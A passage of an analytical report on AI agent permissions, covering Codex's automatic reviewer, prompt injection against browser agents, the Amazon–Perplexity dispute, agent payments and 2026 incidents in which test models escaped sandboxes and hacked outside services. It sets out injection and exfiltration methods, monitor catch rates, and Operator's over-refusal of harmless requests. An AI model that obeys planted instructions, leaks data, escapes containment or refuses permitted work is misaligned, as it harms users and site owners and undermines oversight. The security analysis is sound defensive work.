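Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so only three actions reached a person. In tests on synthetic cases where an agent had gone too far, the reviewer caught 90.3%. OpenAI says the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions.

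Even with far fewer prompts, Codex users behaved much like Claude Code users. Some switched to Full Access, which removes the sandbox as well as the prompts. Others approved commands they didn't understand, and a sizable minority inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

The approval prompt failed as a routine safeguard. Many people stopped reading it or turned it off, and those who did read it often couldn't tell what a command would do. But the agent had shell access even with the prompt, so in theory it could take the same actions before and after the change to auto mode. Users gave up having a person decide on each action before it ran. For someone who had been bypassing all checks, auto mode added a restriction.

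The sandbox does block actions, and neither Rehberger's attack nor Anthropic's tests show that this kind of limit has failed. But it also blocks useful work. OpenAI says its default limits frustrate users and often make long background sessions impossible, because even an ordinary network request has to wait for approval. People who turn on Full Access to avoid these interruptions also remove a working restriction.

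OpenAI (2026) describes company settings that keep Codex in a sandbox and limit where it can connect. OpenAI's employees can't override these settings, but its customers can remove both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option, which the documentation labels "not recommended".

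## Why do browser agents ship while prompt injection is unsolved?

A sandbox can contain a coding agent because most of its work happens in one folder. A browser agent that shops, makes bookings and answers email has to work in the user's accounts on other companies' websites, and those accounts are an attacker's main target. Nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection, yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI search company Perplexity all offer agents that can operate websites.

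### Access without the site's cooperation

A company can connect an agent to an online service through a connector, a tool for that one service. Meta's personal agent Muse connects directly to Gmail, Ticketmaster and Shopify, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. Somebody has to build and maintain each connector, and the service's owner can usually decide what it offers. An agent with a browser doesn't need a connector. It can usually fill in the same order form that people use on a small broadband provider's website, even if the provider has never heard of the agent.

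The seller gets access to most of the web by building one browser tool. The user gets help with tasks that no connector is likely to cover, such as using a dentist's booking page. The user's login matters as much as the browser, because without it the agent can see only public pages.

Site owners lose some control when users send AI agents to their sites. *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, a blog post on web standards by mnot (2026), argues that an ordinary browser protects the user's computer from the site and also gives the site a fairly clear idea of what will happen to its pages. AI agents have no such agreed role, so a site can't tell whether an agent will use its data once, store it or republish it. mnot expects agents to do well inside companies, where contracts cover everyone involved, and to meet more distrust elsewhere.

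Many consumers seem willing to try browser agents despite the risk. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and a week later it was the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. But downloads of a free app are better evidence of curiosity than of trust.

### How an agent joins sites that browsers keep apart

People often have their bank, their inbox and an unfamiliar website open at the same time. This is reasonably safe because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading another site's data.

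An agent can undo this separation without breaking the rule. When it reads the unknown page and then the inbox, the text of both goes into its context, which the language model uses to write its next request. A prompt injection on the page can then affect what the agent does in the inbox. The browser treats all of this as normal activity by the logged-in user.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, describes four ways that data can move where it shouldn't. Untrusted text can enter the agent's context, and so can private data from a site where the user has logged in. The agent can also use its context to change something on a site, or include part of it in a request to an outside server. An attacker can steal private data by planting text that gets the agent to fetch the data and send it to an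 outside server. Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. It didn't name the browsers, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure, and it didn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

Permission prompts only partly protect against prompt injection. A product may ask before its agent sends an email or places an order, but opening a web page also sends a request to whoever runs that page, and the request can carry information. The agent can therefore leak data without triggering a prompt, unless it asks before opening every page, which would make it unbearable to use.

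Trail of Bits' main recommendation is to extend the same-origin policy to agents. The harness would keep a list of the sites and files whose content has entered the conversation, and apply these rules:

- If the list is empty, the agent can contact any site.
- If it contains one site, the agent can contact only that site.
- If it contains more than one, the agent can't contact any site, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model.

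Trail of Bits considers this rule flexible, and it is for work on a single site, but the broadband agent would get stuck almost immediately. After reading a comparison site, it couldn't open the customer's account page, so the customer would have to start separate conversations and copy the figures between them. The rule also gives less protection on sites that show text from strangers. In one of the attacks, the agent leaked private data from a social media account after the user asked for a summary of messages, one of which came from the attacker. The rule doesn't stop this kind of theft if the attacker can collect the data on the same site.

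A blunter remedy, and the most effective boundary for a browser agent, is a separate browser with none of the user's logins. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term fix, but says it would remove much of the convenience that attracts people to these products. Asking users to log in again when necessary restores some of that convenience but interrupts them more often.

### Operator's limits and what became of them

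OpenAI mostly relied on other protections, and its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes in detail the ones it added to its first browser agent. Before adding them, OpenAI tested the model on 100 prompts like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes, 5 of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medicine reminder with the wrong date.

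OpenAI then trained Operator to ask before it finished an action such as a purchase, which reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. When it failed to ask, the result could be a purchase like the $31 egg order. On email services and other sensitive sites, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also trained it to refuse banking transactions and stock trades. When a site required a password or payment details, it asked the user to step in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*.

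OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no protection, the model fell for 62%. Better prompting reduced this to 47%, and the final model still fell for 23%, or about 7. OpenAI judged only one of those truly concerning, and a separate monitor that watched the screen for planted instructions caught it. The monitor missed one of 77 attempts from OpenAI's own testing and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Less than a month after the launch, Willison (2025) described a demonstration in which Operator leaked a private email address from a site the user was logged in to.

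These limits made Operator less useful. On OpenAI's standard test, it wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

A later version, built on OpenAI's o3 model, kept the confirmations, the supervision and the refusals. OpenAI reported that it asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, and in every financial transaction in the test. The products that followed changed more:

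| Operator's limit in January 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Asks before purchases, emails and deletions | Kept in the o3 version. Users of ChatGPT Work still approve important actions. |
| Works on sensitive sites only while the user watches | Kept in the o3 version, but hard to combine with the scheduled tasks in ChatGPT Work. |
| Refuses banking transactions and other high-risk tasks | Kept in the o3 version. |
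| Asks the user to enter passwords | Meta replaced this in Muse with stored logins that the agent can use but not see. |
| Available to a small group of users | Dropped. By July 2026, the desktop version of ChatGPT Work was on every plan. |

The July 2025 ChatGPT agent required supervision while it sent email. But ChatGPT Work, released a year later, can start tasks on a schedule or when an event occurs, and those tasks can use the browser, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser*. A task that starts overnight can't depend on someone watching. It could pause when it reached a sensitive site, but it would then stay unfinished until the user woke up. The article mentions approval of important actions but not supervised sites or refused tasks. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI dropped them, because launch coverage rarely lists refusals.

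OpenAI also had its own browser, Atlas, which it scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026. It kept giving agents browser access by moving Atlas's agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI said it was using lessons from Atlas to add multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and support for account logins. It pointed users to an extension for Google's Chrome browser.

OpenAI was fairly candid about the remaining risk when it launched Operator. It said it had dealt with every known case of prompt injection but expected attackers to invent more. It added that many of its protections were machine learning models, which nobody yet knows how to make fully resistant to attack. For the o3 version, it judged the remaining risk of private data leaks to be low after reviewing nine scenarios by hand, which is very few to support that conclusion.

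### The Trajectory Labs test

Newer models resist planted instructions much better, at least in tests. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios 10 times each. Anthropic commissioned the work but did not see the scenarios in advance. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% in Full Access mode.

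Auto mode contributed little to Claude's result, because there were almost no successful attacks for its classifier to stop. With all permission checks bypassed, an average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 attempts if the figure covers the same three models. The difference between OpenAI's two modes is more informative, because it suggests that automatic review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

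The test also didn't fully compare the two companies' products. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, so it didn't test the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results mainly measure the underlying models. OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. The attacks were tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't tested. This could have hurt the newer Claude models if they share its weaknesses, or helped them if Anthropic had already fixed those weaknesses.

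The 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so zero successes is weaker evidence of safety than it would be from 720 different attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of some larger set, the result would be consistent with up to about 4% of that set still working against a model.

Attackers can also repeat themselves cheaply. If an attack succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

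1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 5.83% success rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. At 0.09%, that takes about 770 attempts, but a web page can reach many agents without extra effort by the attacker. If 100,000 agents read a page with a 0.09% success rate, it would hijack about 90 of them.

Even this calculation assumes average attacks, while a real attacker can keep only the ones that work. Rehberger claimed his 80% success rate against auto mode with Opus 5, one of the models that had resisted all 720 attempts. He attacked a coding agent, not a shopping assistant, but he tailored his method to the target, which Trajectory Labs had not done in its tests.

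Defenders can adapt too. After one test session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised its Operator monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Before the update, the monitor missed about a fifth of the attacks, and outside a test, OpenAI would have learned of them from the first victims. Improving a defense against some attacks can also weaken it against others. When Anthropic strengthened its classifier after Apollo Research's attacks, the classifier began to miss about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught.

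A logged-in browser benefits nearly every user immediately, while a successful attack may affect very few. The one boundary that would reliably prevent such attacks would also remove much of the benefit. Low measured rates of successful attacks make the remaining risk look acceptable, and a company that waited for a complete solution might wait years while competitors signed up its customers. Users and websites probably bear most of the direct harm, so the seller has less reason to wait than they do.

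### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Websites can also impose their own limits. The leading legal case concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to an appeals court's description, quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.

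Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause AI shopping on Amazon's site, then resumed it with Comet disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. TinyFish's company newsletter *The Browser Was Never Neutral. Now Something Is Testing the Terms* reports that Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025 and that Perplexity released a workaround within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store.

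The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that ban on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court found that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". "Tool" has a different meaning here than in "tool AI", since Comet's assistant plainly takes actions. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

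The court limited its decision to this law and these facts, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog on which McCarthy's article appeared, added that if Perplexity isn't responsible for the access, Amazon might pursue the users instead. He thought courts might also look more closely at what agent makers do to help. A company that helped too much could become responsible itself, though nobody knows how much help would be too much.

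Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the actions of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had cut some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The suit continues, but Amazon has no ruling that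 would let it use the anti-hacking law to keep agents out.

### Muse and the retailers' rules

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, less than two weeks after its launch. Amazon had asked Meta to exclude its store, and Meta had refused. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

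Some of Amazon's stated reasons concern safety. It said Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps logins in secure storage and can't see them. It also said that Muse runs in a virtual machine and asks before sensitive actions, and that a second agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends online. Secure storage protects the password, but planted instructions can work without it if the agent is already logged in, so Sentinel and the confirmations matter more against prompt injection.

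Other reasons are commercial. Amazon told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, as Constantin reported. Perplexity made the point more bluntly during its own dispute with Amazon, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also has its own shopping agents, including one that buys from other companies' sites. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), which broke the news of the block, placed it in a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

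Amazon's actions don't clearly show whether it fears fraud or competition, because either would give a shop good reason to want unfamiliar software to identify itself. Amazon's own external shopping agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so the demand is at least consistent with Amazon's own practice. But its spokesperson said that agents should respect a company's decision about whether to take part, which would let Amazon refuse even a perfectly secure agent. That looks more like a wish to keep customers, though Amazon's security complaints could still be correct.

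Two other large retailers have set conditions for agents. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that Walmart planned to let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, or approve every order. Home Depot said it would admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, and it was discussing with Meta how Muse could do this. These rules address mistakes and accountability fairly directly. The retailers also have a commercial interest in admitting agents, which can bring them sales. In a PYMNTS survey, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on such sales.

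A spending cap that the shop enforces still works if someone hijacks the agent, because the agent can't override it. It also doesn't depend on the AI company, which might loosen its own limits to keep up with a rival. However, it protects the customer only in that shop, and only if the agent uses the shop's official channel for agents. Permission files, in which a site lists what automated visitors may do, have the same limits. Websites have long used one called robots.txt to tell search engines which pages to avoid, and it works only on visitors that obey it. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser can ignore such a file, and the shop may not notice.

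## Why has payment access widened more slowly?

An agent can get into an online shop by posing as an ordinary browser, but a card payment needs the agreement of the customer's bank as well as the shop. OpenAI took about 18 months to go from offering a browser agent to a few subscribers to offering one on every plan. By contrast, it added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, dropped it about five months later, and returned to payments in November 2026 with a wallet that requires the user to approve every purchase.

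A logged-in browser with a saved card could already pay for things. What has widened slowly is the payment access that companies deliberately offer.

### Instant Checkout and its withdrawal

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025 for ChatGPT users in the United States, including those on the free plan. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), a shopper could tap "Buy" next to a product, confirm the order, address and card, and pay without leaving the chat. Shoppers could buy one item at a time from US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI said more than a million Shopify shops would follow. ChatGPT sent the order details to the shop through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI had developed with the payments company Stripe. A payment token replaced the card number and worked only for the agreed amount at that shop.

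Many people could use Instant Checkout, but ChatGPT did little more than pass on the form after the user had picked the product and pressed the button.

Shops took on most of the costs. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* told them they remained responsible for refunds and chargebacks, which are payments that a bank takes back from a shop after a customer disputes them. They also paid a fee of 4% of the sale, according to Fortune (2026), which reported that merchants found it too expensive. A shop that normally makes $10 on a $100 order would have given up $4 of that. When several shops sold the same item, their use of Instant Checkout was one factor in how OpenAI ranked them, though OpenAI said it didn't favour Instant Checkout products in its results.

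OpenAI quietly removed the feature on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. On 24 March, OpenAI explained in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that the first version had not been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. Walmart introduced an app inside ChatGPT the same day, with its own payments and loyalty scheme.

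Several people involved in the programme were blunter, telling Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) and other outlets that Instant Checkout hadn't driven sales and that merchants preferred to let ChatGPT find the customer and handle the rest themselves. This fits OpenAI's explanation quite well, since a shop that gets few extra orders has little reason to pay 4% and give up its own checkout page. But these people gave no sales figures, so it isn't clear whether shoppers disliked buying in a chat or found too few shops there.

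OpenAI next turned to the card networks, announcing a partnership with Visa in June 2026. Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would be able to set spending caps, limit which shops an agent could use, and decide which purchases needed approval. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* noted that there was no launch date, price or product yet.

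The product released on 13 November was more cautious than the June plan. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI developed with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires approval for every purchase. It was first available to adult US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and works through "dots", the personal agents that OpenAI had recently released. Tyagi adds in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* that the wallet doesn't work in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT Work or standalone Codex.

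OpenAI's product lead for payments, Chaya Nayak, called ChatGPT Wallet the next step after product discovery, saying people who find something they want should be able to buy it. OpenAI said the limited start would let it learn from real use and improve reliability with banks and card networks. Luke Gebb of American Express gave a similar reason, quoted in Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026): "It just makes sense to watch it, start it in a contained environment".

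The wallet also removes two of the merchants' objections. OpenAI takes no share of sales for now, and shops keep their own checkouts. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that the wallet's tokens work with existing checkout systems, so in principle a shop has nothing to build. Instant Checkout needed an integration with each merchant, much like a connector, while the agent can use the wallet at any shop that doesn't block its browser.

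### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose a Pro subscriber asks a dot to buy wireless headphones for under $150. The agent searches, picks a pair and fills the shop's cart. The wallet doesn't protect the user at this stage. The agent may overlook a better pair, or a planted instruction on a review page may steer it to a particular seller.

The user then sees the merchant, items, total and selected card, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). The screen can also include delivery terms and any recurring payments. An attentive user will notice a wrong quantity, a total of $190 or an unwanted subscription, and would have noticed Operator's $31 egg order. But the screen won't show that another shop sells the same headphones for $110, or that they fall apart after six months, and a user who handed over the search to save effort is unlikely to know. If they approve a bad choice, the payment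 still goes through.

The face or fingerprint check that follows protects strongly against prompt injection, because an agent misled by planted text can add an item to the cart but can't complete the check itself. It should also stop a thief who has only the user's ChatGPT password. It doesn't show that the user read the screen, though someone who approves two purchases a week is less likely to stop reading the prompts than a programmer who answers a hundred a day.

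After approval, the card network issues a token in place of the real card details, and OpenAI says each token is specific to one purchase. A thief should therefore be able to do very little with a stolen token, and the agent can't use it for a second order. The token doesn't protect the buyer if a dishonest seller fails to deliver the goods. The bank that issued the card can still refuse the payment, and the shop can cancel the order, so OpenAI tells users to check for the shop's own confirmation.

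Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that this could help with disputes. If the shop charges more than the agreed total, the record should help the customer. But it may help the shop if the customer approved the wrong headphones and later claims that the agent bought them without permission. The card's usual protection against faulty goods doesn't cover working headphones that the customer dislikes, so a refund would depend on the shop's returns policy.

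In June, eWeek's *Visa, OpenAI Partnership Could Let ChatGPT Agents Shop for Users* noted that the companies hadn't explained what would happen if an agent misunderstood its instructions and bought the wrong thing. Having customers approve every purchase avoids much of that problem, because they have agreed to the final order.

The problem will return if OpenAI goes ahead with its plan to let users approve purchases in advance by amount, category or period. It intends to add safeguards based on biometric checks and the authorisation records. A grocery limit of $100 a week would cap losses at that amount even if someone hijacked the agent, provided the bank or card network enforced it. Limits by category are harder to enforce because supermarkets also sell gift cards and televisions. Yan's experiment also gives some reason for caution, since rules set in advance blocked less overreach than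 individual approval did.

### Signed mandates and stablecoin payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is an open standard for proving what a user authorised. It relies on digital signatures, which show who approved a record and reveal any later change to it. In Google's original design, there are three kinds of signed record, called mandates:

- An intent mandate states what the user wants and on what conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200 in total.
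- A cart mandate fixes the exact items and price from a particular shop.
- A payment mandate tells the card network and bank that an agent was involved, and whether the user was present.

A user who is present approves the final cart, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. A user who will be absent signs the intent mandate in advance, and the agent can then complete any purchase that meets the mandate's conditions. If the agent pays $260 for the tickets, anyone who compares the two records can see that it broke the limit. This makes it easier to decide who is responsible for a mistake, but the mandates can't record a preference that the user forgot to mention. The records would still match if the agent bought two $90 seats behind a pillar, for example, because the user never asked for a clear view.

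American Express has a related scheme. According to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, cardholders use the American Express app to authorise particular agents, see which have access to their account and review outstanding purchase intentions. American Express also captures and validates what the customer meant to buy, and gives merchants signals they can use to check the transaction.

x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets a program pay without anyone approving each payment. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's standards reserved long ago but websites hardly used. An agent requests something from a server, such as market data. The server replies with the code, a price and payment details. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token designed to keep a steady value, typically one dollar),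 and repeats the request. The server sends the data once it or a payment service has checked the payment.

These payments can be worth less than a cent, and an agent may make hundreds of them during one task. Approving each one would take far more of the user's time than such small amounts justify. The simplest protection is to keep very little in the agent's wallet, because the agent can't spend more than the wallet holds. Like a sandbox, this limits the damage without anyone having to judge each action. But if the money goes to the wrong seller, there is normally no bank to reverse the payment.

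| | ChatGPT Wallet | Agent Payments Protocol, user absent | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | Each purchase | Conditions, signed in advance | Usually only the funds or limits given to the agent |
| Who can stop a payment | The user, shop, card network or bank | The shop, card network or bank, if the agent pays by card | The seller, or software limits on the agent's wallet |
| After a mistaken payment | The shop's returns policy, or a card dispute if the case qualifies | The same, with the signed conditions as evidence | A refund if the seller agrees |

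The designs can be combined, and Google worked with Coinbase on an extension that lets agents pay in stablecoins. Developers therefore already have ways to let an agent pay without a person present, so missing technology does not explain why OpenAI decided to start by requiring a fingerprint for every purchase.

### Who pays for a bad purchase

Payment access may have widened more slowly because a payment mistake causes a clear loss, and it is obvious who will complain. If a coding agent deletes a file, the user usually bears the loss, and nobody else may hear about it. A mistaken purchase appears on a card statement with an exact amount. The customer can dispute it, and then the bank and the shop have to settle who pays.

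Fortune describes banks' and retailers' concerns about overspending, wrong items, and customers who say they never authorised a purchase. Riskified's *Who owns the risk when AI pays?* gives the example of sneakers ordered through ChatGPT. Three weeks later, the cardholder tells the bank they never bought them. A thief may have used the card, or the customer may regret the purchase. The shop received a valid token and sent the goods, but Riskified says that shops, not AI companies, have to reimburse the bank in many such cases.

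Riskified sells fraud prevention to shops, so it benefits if they worry about fraud, but its basic claim about liability agrees with OpenAI's instructions to Instant Checkout merchants. At a 10% profit margin, a shop needs nine good orders to make up for one of the same size whose payment the bank reverses after the goods have shipped.

Disputes also seem to have mattered to ChatGPT Wallet's designers, since the approval screen, the fingerprint and the record all help to show that the customer agreed to a particular purchase. However, the people who told Modern Retail why Instant Checkout failed cited poor sales and control of the transaction, and none of the reported complaints was about a wave of disputed orders. Fear of losses therefore explains the wallet's safeguards better than it explains Instant Checkout's failure.

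### Card networks as gatekeepers

A company can give an agent a shell with only the user's permission. For a card payment, it also needs the agreement of the card network, the bank that issued the card and the shop, and any of them can refuse. The wallet, for example, doesn't accept virtual cards, and customers of the bank Chase must be the primary account holder. Fraud systems may also flag a legitimate agent's order as fraud and decline it, so OpenAI is working with four fraud-prevention companies and three payment providers to make legitimate agents easier to recognise. Some merchants, including Amazon, Delta and United Airlines, refuse agents altogether.

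The card networks seem keen to take part. Visa announced its partnership with OpenAI five months before the wallet was ready, Mastercard launched a similar offering, and American Express built its own scheme. They earn money from card payments and would presumably rather process agents' purchases than lose them to stablecoins. Mastercard seems to want to set conditions for agents rather than keep them out. At the wallet's launch, the company's Sherri Haymond said that an agent's purchase should "strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments", as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands into payments with ChatGPT Wallet* reported.

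If the networks were the main obstacle, payment tools that developers can publish without the networks' permission should have spread much faster. Stein's count of MCP servers able to make payments rose about 34-fold in the year or so to February 2026, while the number of public MCP tools of all kinds rose about 36-fold, so published payment tools roughly kept pace with tools overall. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, some of the payment servers probably use cards, and a published tool may never make a payment. It gives some support to the idea that gatekeepers slowed the consumer products, but it can't show by how much.

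### The small cost of approval

The time a check takes matters less for shopping than for coding. If someone makes three purchases a week through an agent and takes 20 seconds to approve each, they spend a minute a week on approvals. A programmer who answers 100 shell prompts a day at five seconds each loses more than eight minutes every day, and the agent may stop work each time. A purchase is also easier to judge, because most people understand a price and a picture of headphones better than a shell command.

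Approving a purchase takes little effort, which is probably the best explanation for why approval has lasted in consumer products while Claude Code dropped it as the default. Engadget notes that Meta's Muse also uses a security check for each purchase, so neither company gains an obvious advantage by removing it. But the ease of approval can't explain the weak sales of Instant Checkout or the limited launch of the wallet. A convenient check should have made it easier to offer payment access early.

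Approving each purchase would become more of a burden if agents began to buy small things often. Visa and OpenAI said their system could eventually let coding agents buy computing power and other developer services. An agent might need 200 paid data requests to finish a job, which is close to the situation x402 was designed for. The agent's user would have the same reason to remove the checks as the programmers who turned off shell prompts.

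### Do people want agents to buy things?

Companies report very few orders from AI agents. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that Uber received about 320 million bookings from people in the week of Halloween and four from AI agents. DoorDash, which delivers billions of orders a year, had received several hundred from agents. Airbnb's chief executive called the share of bookings made by agents negligible and suggested that many people like to research their own trips.

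One reason, according to Uber's chief financial officer, is that booking a ride takes about 50 seconds, so an agent can save little effort. If the customer spends 20 seconds describing the trip and 15 approving it, the agent saves at most 15 seconds, and the customer may worry about whether it chose the right pickup point. An agent could save people much more effort when they change broadband provider, but they rarely do that.

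DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, told investors in August that orders from AI partners were low because most AI companies were putting business customers and coding tools first, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026). DoorDash has an interest in this explanation, since it runs its own ordering agent, which can fill a grocery cart in under two minutes. The explanation still has some merit, because the Halloween figures predate ChatGPT Wallet and people can't place many orders through products that are barely available. The companies may also have missed some agents, because an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look like a human customer.

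Instant Checkout is a somewhat better test of demand, since OpenAI offered it free to a very large number of people who were already using ChatGPT to look for products. If the accounts given to Modern Retail are right, few of them bought anything that way. The test still had serious faults. Instant Checkout sold only single items from a limited set of shops, and users had to choose the item and press the button themselves. It is therefore better evidence about demand for a checkout inside a chat than for an agent that does the whole errand.

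Market forecasts are much more optimistic. In *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT*, EMARKETER forecasts that US online sales through AI platforms will pass $20 billion in 2026 and reach $144 billion within three years. EMARKETER sells market research, so it has a commercial interest in such forecasts, and sales through AI platforms can include those where the AI only recommends a product. EMARKETER also says that true agentic commerce is still largely unavailable to consumers. It cites a survey in which 83% of shoppers had recently used an AI tool while shopping, which shows strong interest in advice but doesn't measure how many would let an agent pay.

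Weak demand seems the most likely reason that agents have bought so little, though the evidence is limited and demand is weak partly because good products are scarce. Merchants' reluctance reduced purchases further. The risk of disputes and the ease of approving an order better explain why the wallet launched with a fingerprint check for each one. The card networks seem to have influenced the terms of access more than the timing.

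ChatGPT Wallet could help separate these explanations, because it has no merchant fee and works with existing checkouts. If OpenAI offers it to all users and few buy anything even at shops that accept agents, the problem is demand. If many people approve purchases that banks or shops then decline, those banks and shops limit payment access more than they now appear to. A company could test the effect of losses by promising some customers a refund for any mistaken purchase and comparing their spending with that of similar customers who weren't promised one. Once pre-approval is available, the share of customers who choose it will show how much they mind the fingerprint check.

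Purchases by coding agents may show sooner what is holding payment access back. They are frequent and dull, so people have good reason to delegate them and little patience for approving each one. If card payments by coding agents grow quickly while consumer shopping by agents stays flat, the networks' caution can't be the main obstacle, because both use the same networks.

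## Did the security incidents of 2026 lead companies to withdraw access?

AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by restricting the models they were still training and testing, in some cases severely. As far as their announcements show, neither company took an existing shell, browser or payment feature away from customers.

In July, OpenAI models being tested escaped from a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Fortune, 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy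 officer, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

These incidents are an imperfect test of whether harm leads companies to withdraw access, because customers were not using the models, and taking a browser agent away from subscribers would not have fixed a faulty test environment. In the Hugging Face and Claude cases, the companies had also deliberately run the models without the usual safeguards.

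A company also has to notice the harm before it can respond. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar says the earliest Anthropic incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

### OpenAI's two pauses

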